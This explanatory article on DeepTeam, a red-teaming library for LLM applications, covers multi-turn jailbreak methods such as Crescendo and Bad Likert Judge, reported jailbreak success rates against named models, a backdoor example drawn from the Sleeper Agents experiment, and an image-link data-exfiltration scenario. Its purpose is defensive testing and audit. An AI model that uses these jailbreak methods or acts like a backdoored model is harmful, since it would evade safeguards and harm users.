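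Crescendo comes from Russinovich, Salem and Eldan at Microsoft. *Crescendo Attack*, HiveTrace's documentation for another implementation, explains their algorithm. One judge checks each reply for a refusal, and another checks whether the attack has reached its goal. By default, HiveTrace allows ten rounds per conversation and up to ten fresh conversations, so one attack can take up to 100 rounds.

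Bad Likert Judge comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The attack asks the target to rate how harmful texts are on a Likert scale, the kind of rating scale used in surveys, then exploits that role to get it to write harmful content. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports "significant bypass rates" for this method and Crescendo against DeepSeek's models.

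Sequential jailbreaking leads the target towards restricted content through a staged conversation. Confident AI describes it in only one line of the README, with no scoring rule or published origin. The general stopping rule for multi-turn attacks probably applies to it and to Bad Likert Judge.

Developers can also add a single-turn method to each step of a conversation, for example by putting every message of a linear attack into a role play. Confident AI recommends multi-turn attacks for chatbots, and adding single-turn methods to them for chatbots that can use outside resources. Each round can require a call to the attacker, the target and the judge, so ten rounds could take 30 calls before the final verdict.

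Gradual attacks such as crescendo also depend on the target keeping the conversation history. The sample callback in the README passes on a single message, so an application that stores no history could treat each step as a new conversation. The developer should check that earlier messages reach the model.

### How DeepTeam chooses the methods

DeepTeam picks attack methods at random from the developer's list rather than trying every method on every vulnerability. A method's weight sets how likely it is to be picked. If role play has a weight of 2 and ROT13 a weight of 1, DeepTeam picks role play two thirds of the time and ROT13 one third.

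Confident AI is not entirely clear about how often DeepTeam draws an attack method. DeepEval drew one each time it modified an attack, but DeepTeam's documentation describes the sampling as "per vulnerability type". If that means one draw per type, the bank's run of 15 attacks on three types would use at most three methods. The calculations below assume a separate draw for each attack, as in DeepEval.

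If all 27 methods are equally likely, ten draws use about 8.5 different methods on average (27 × (1 − (26/27)¹⁰)), and the bank's 15 draws would use about 12. Using every method at least once would take about 105 draws on average, and trying each one on every vulnerability type would take far more. The bank's three vulnerability types and 27 methods make 81 combinations, and its run would cover about 14 of them.

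A short run can therefore miss a serious weakness by chance. If one method always made the bank's chatbot fail and the other 26 never did, fifteen draws would miss that method 57% of the time, and the chatbot would then get a perfect score. Two runs can also differ only because one happens to include stronger attacks. To find out whether translation gets past the chatbot's defences, a developer can list only that method and run it many times.

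### Whether these attacks still work

No one appears to have published an independent test of how often DeepTeam's attacks succeed against named models. Older results for similar methods are of little use. For example, Vongthongsri cites a study in which a few queries jailbroke GPT-4, but OpenAI released that model in 2023.

Hong and colleagues' more recent comparison covers 16 attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and translation. A GPT-4.1-mini judge decided whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies from the six models they tested through online services.

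| Model | Plain requests | Average across 16 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 5% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 11% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 39% | 94% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26% | 46% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 49% | 91% |

Most fixed rewrites had almost no effect on GPT-5.2, which suggests that DeepTeam's simple encodings would rarely work on it either. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks but gave harmful replies to 68% of requests under CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding task. The most successful attack on each model was CodeChameleon, GPTFuzzer or DRA. DeepTeam lists none of these, so an application could pass all of DeepTeam's single-turn attacks and still fail against a method it doesn't include.

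These figures are for models without extra protection, while DeepTeam usually tests a whole application. When Hong and colleagues added defences such as input and output filters to the same six models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.5% to 11.3%.

Attacks spread over a conversation seem more dangerous. Shen and colleagues tested their own multi-turn method, AMT-X, on six models, including GPT-5.2, with seven harmful goals for each. Across three runs, it succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases by a lenient standard and in 67% to 79% when the reply had to contain complete, usable detail. Hong and colleagues used different requests and judges, so the gap between the two studies does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

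Attack length made a large difference in the AMT-X experiment. When Shen and colleagues stopped the attack after the early stages, which probe the target's limits and look for contradictions in its refusals, lenient success fell to between 29% and 36%. If a developer sets a low turn limit in DeepTeam to save money, an application may pass because the attack ended too soon.

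## How DeepTeam maps its tests to the OWASP Top 10 and other risk frameworks

Developers can give DeepTeam a risk framework instead of choosing vulnerabilities and attack methods one by one. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The list ranks ten kinds of risk and recommends defences against each. OWASP published the first version in August 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026, according to the security firm DeepStrike.

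To test an application against the OWASP Top 10, a developer passes an OWASPTop10 object to DeepTeam's red_team function. The object's preset vulnerabilities and attack methods override any that the developer supplied. A developer who wants both the OWASP tests and a custom test, such as one for gender bias, therefore has to run red_team twice.

According to *Red Teaming Frameworks & Policies*, part of the documentation for Confident AI's paid platform, each risk category in such a preset has its own vulnerabilities and attack methods, and the platform tries every method on every vulnerability in the category. A category with four vulnerabilities and five methods produces 20 test cases, so ten such categories would produce 200. The open-source library normally picks methods at random, so if it does the same for a preset, it may try only some of the combinations.

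### The ten categories and their tests

The README for DeepTeam 1.0.9 refers to the "right vulnerabilities and attacks" for each category but doesn't list them. *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, which Confident AI published when red teaming was still part of DeepEval, does include a list. The table shows that older mapping, along with what the text of a reply can reveal about each risk. DeepTeam's preset may differ, since the library now covers many more vulnerabilities. The risk assessment from a run shows which ones the preset used.

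| 2025 category | Tests in the older DeepEval mapping | What a reply can show | What a reply cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | The prompt injection attack method, with any vulnerability | The target obeyed an injected instruction | Whether an injection planted in a document or in memory would work later |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | PII leakage, prompt leakage, patent disclosure | The target produced what looks like private data | Whether the data is real, and where it came from |
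| 3. Supply chain | None directly | Harm that a faulty component may have caused | Which component is at fault |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | Bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content, personal safety | The target gives harmful answers | Whether anyone tampered with the data |
| 5. Improper output handling | None | The reply contains dangerous code or links | What the receiving program does with them |
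| 6. Excessive agency | Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy | The target offers to overstep its role, or claims that it did | What the target did, and which permissions it has |
| 7. System prompt leakage | Prompt leakage (credentials, instructions, guards, roles) | The target produced what look like its instructions | Whether they match the real ones, unless the developer compares them |
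| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | The answer draws on the wrong document | How the search index stores and separates documents |
| 9. Misinformation | Factual errors, unsupported claims, false expertise, discrediting competitors | The target made a claim that the judge recognises as false | Errors that the judge would make too |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | None | The reply is unusually long | The computing time and money spent on it |

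The OWASP list includes prompt injection as a risk in its own right, but DeepEval treated it as a way to test for other vulnerabilities. A pass rate for bias under prompt injection shows how often injected text failed to produce a biased reply. The same application might resist injections that ask for stereotypes but follow ones that ask for account data, so prompt injection has no single score independent of the vulnerabilities chosen.

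The mapping also puts tests for the same four types of prompt leakage under both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, so one badly protected system prompt could cause failures in both categories.

Confident AI seems to have put the page together quickly. The page's definition of prompt injection is copied from the one for sensitive information disclosure. The sample code for poisoning uses `IllegalActivityType` without importing it, so Python would stop with an error.

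### The gaps

Four of the ten categories had no tests of their own. For the supply chain category, Confident AI acknowledged that DeepEval could not detect an outdated package or a licensing problem, only consequences such as leaks or misinformation. For improper output handling, embedding weaknesses and unbounded consumption, the page only described the risk.

DeepTeam's newer vulnerabilities could narrow two of these gaps, one of which is embedding weaknesses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and retrieval systems compare embeddings to find relevant documents. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, warns that when several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents even if the login controls work. DeepTeam's cross-context retrieval test checks whether data crosses boundaries like the one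 between customers, but a pass would not show that the index keeps customers' data separate.

The other is improper output handling, a fault in the program that receives the model's text. Suppose an attacker gets the bank's chatbot to include an image link in its reply, with the customer's account number in the link's address. If the customer's browser loads the image automatically, it sends the number to the attacker's server. DeepTeam reads the reply through the callback, so its judge could notice the link, but the test doesn't include a browser, so it can't show whether one would load the image. DeepTeam's SQL injection and shell injection tests cover related cases, in which the application passes text to a database or a command line. The README does not specify whether the OWASP preset includes any of these tests.

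The remaining two gaps, supply chain and consumption, are harder for DeepTeam to close. None of its 35 built-in vulnerabilities measures the resources a request uses, and none inspects the packages or model files that an application depends on. Tool metadata poisoning covers only one part of the supply chain, where someone has corrupted the descriptions of an agent's tools. A downloaded model file can contain code that runs as soon as the application loads it, before the model answers any prompt, so the developer needs a software scanner to check for it. For consumption, the developer could have the callback record the time and tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) used by each request, then look for attacks that use far more than normal questions.

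### Why biased replies are a poor test for poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a model or build its embeddings. Suppose the bank further trains (fine-tunes) its chatbot on customer conversations from an outside supplier. An attacker who can edit those conversations could make the chatbot hostile to some group of borrowers. Under the older mapping, DeepTeam would look for this by testing for bias, toxicity and three other kinds of harmful content.

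If the chatbot then gives biased replies, the bank still doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the data. Models pick up stereotypes from ordinary text, and OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists unverified training data as a cause of biased output alongside deliberate attacks. A badly worded system prompt could have the same effect. The bank could test whether the new data made the difference by sending the same prompts to the model from before fine-tuning. But the supplier's real customer conversations may have been biased, so someone would also have to find the conversations responsible and work out who wrote them.

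Clean replies don't rule out poisoning either. OWASP warns that poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hard to detect because it leaves a model's behaviour unchanged until a particular trigger appears. It refers readers to *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment. The security site LLM Armor recounts that the experiment trained models to write safe code in normal use but insert security flaws when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and that this behaviour survived safety training.

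DeepTeam's simulator model has almost no chance of finding such a trigger by accident. A string of eight random lower-case letters, for example, has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Running more attacks hardly helps, because the fault might never appear without the trigger.

The tests would give the bank little evidence about whether its model was poisoned, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of models fine-tuned on data like this are poisoned, and that the tests find bias in 60% of the poisoned models and 40% of the others. A biased result would raise the probability of poisoning from 5% to about 7% (0.03 ÷ 0.41), and a clean result would lower it to about 3% (0.02 ÷ 0.59).

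OWASP recommends red teaming alongside other defences, including recording where data came from, keeping versions of each dataset so that changes are visible, and watching for anomalies during training. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives the example of an attacker who plants a backdoor in a training database and later tries to trigger it with a specific input. To test for this, a security tester at the bank could try to plant a backdoor in a copy of the system, and a custom DeepTeam attack could then send the trigger. This would show whether an outsider could poison the chatbot, but not whether someone already had.

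### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026. It kept all ten categories but moved eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. DeepTeam 1.0.9, the version on PyPI that month, still offered the 2025 list. In November, a screenshot in the documentation for Confident AI's paid platform still showed the label "LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection". OWASP's main web page for the list also still had the 2025 entries that month, according to DeepStrike.

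The change in numbering could cause mistakes. LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025 and is unbounded consumption in 2026. If the bank's report shows a pass for "LLM06" without the year, an auditor using the new list could conclude that the chatbot had passed a test for runaway costs, but the older mapping had no tests for that. A report should give the edition as well as the number.

OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti, earlier editions relied on a vote by practitioners. For the new edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote now counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

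The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to block it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrate the risk. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents, and rose from ninth place to seventh.

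Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incidents supported the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, the same three types that the DeepEval mapping tests. The new ranking gives more weight to this category, which DeepTeam tests, but the text of a reply is weak evidence of it. A developer can read an agent's actual permissions in its configuration without attacking anything.

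System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure and dropped from seventh to eighth. The category now includes everything an application shows the model but not the user, such as tool descriptions and policy text retrieved from a database. The four types of prompt leakage in the older mapping don't mention either. DeepTeam's system reconnaissance test might draw out tool descriptions, if the preset includes that test.

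OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context, and to keep passwords out of it. OWASP rates exposure from informational to critical, depending on what leaks and what an attacker could do with it. DeepTeam's pass-or-fail score would be the same for a leaked instruction to be polite and a leaked database password.

Improper output handling fell the most, from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened it to cover text that can control a programmer's terminal and apps that automatically load links. Unbounded consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth, because attackers can trigger heavy computation with requests that take little effort to send, especially in models that reason at length before answering. The older mapping has no tests for four categories, and unbounded consumption is the only one of them that moved up. A bank that uses the ranking to set priorities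 should worry more about the missing tests for unbounded consumption than about output handling.

### The other presets

Confident AI calls DeepTeam's five other presets "AI safety frameworks", but they include two catalogues of threats, a management guide and two datasets.

OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. It covers models that act through tools and remember earlier sessions, whereas the original list covers models used as components of an application. Its risks include goal hijacking and rogue agents. A comparison from AASTF, a rival testing tool, rates DeepTeam's coverage of the agentic list as partial and notes that DeepTeam doesn't intercept tool calls. AASTF's makers have an interest in that comparison, and their tool's own full interception works only with LangGraph, one of several toolkits for building agents. However, DeepTeam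 does depend on the developer's callback to report which tools an agent used.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, based on real-world observations. Some of these techniques don't involve prompting the target. For example, attackers may prepare malicious material in advance on their own computers. According to DeepTeam's documentation, its ATLAS preset covers this stage by checking whether the target helps to create such material or accepts poisoned examples. The suggested tests use the illegal activity vulnerability, several custom vulnerabilities, and attacks such as role play, ROT13 and crescendo. This is a reasonable way to test whether the application would help attackers, but it doesn't test what attackers do themselves.

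The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is guidance for organisations. Best AI Security Tools' *AI Security Audit Frameworks* lists its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. DeepTeam's results could contribute to the measure function. They can't show whether the bank has put anyone in charge of the chatbot's risks or decided what to do when a test fails, because the chatbot's replies don't contain that information.

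BeaverTails and Aegis are datasets. Webster's *Red Team Your LLM with BeaverTails* uses BeaverTails to test models on harmful topics including discrimination, violence and drug abuse. According to the security firm Mindgard, the second version of Aegis contains 33,416 safety-labeled exchanges between people and language models. The datasets' fixed prompts make results easy to compare. But both datasets are public, so developers may have trained their models on the same prompts, and a high pass rate might not carry over to new ones. Neither dataset was designed around a particular application, so they wouldn't test whether the bank's chatbot protects its customers' accounts.

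### What a passed preset says about compliance

Confident AI advertises "audit-ready reports" on its platform, and its sales page for red teaming says "we cover the OWASP LLM Top 10" and the agentic list "out of the box". The page's examples include insecure output handling, one of the categories the older mapping had no test for. Confident AI may have added one since, but "cover" could mean anything from a single relevant prompt to a thorough test.

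The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* points out that the OWASP Top 10 imposes no rules or certification requirements. Nobody can therefore be certified as compliant with it. A customer or regulator could still require a company to address the ten risks, but would have to decide what counts as enough, because OWASP has no official standard for an application to pass.

DeepTeam measures how often a model resists attacks, whereas OWASP's 2026 edition mainly advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone does fool it. Suppose one bank's chatbot resists all 15 attacks in a test but can transfer money without further checks. Another bank's chatbot agrees to make transfers in several of the attacks, but the bank's code blocks them all. The first chatbot gets the better pass rate, even though the second bank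 has followed OWASP's advice more closely.

A preset result can still be useful evidence in an audit if the bank describes it precisely. The bank could report how many attacks DeepTeam 1.0.9 ran for each category of the 2025 list, name the simulator and evaluation models, and attach the failures. For supply chain and unbounded consumption, it would need other evidence, such as a software inventory and records of spending limits. If the report leaves those categories blank, the auditor can see that nobody tested them, which an overall pass rate would hide.
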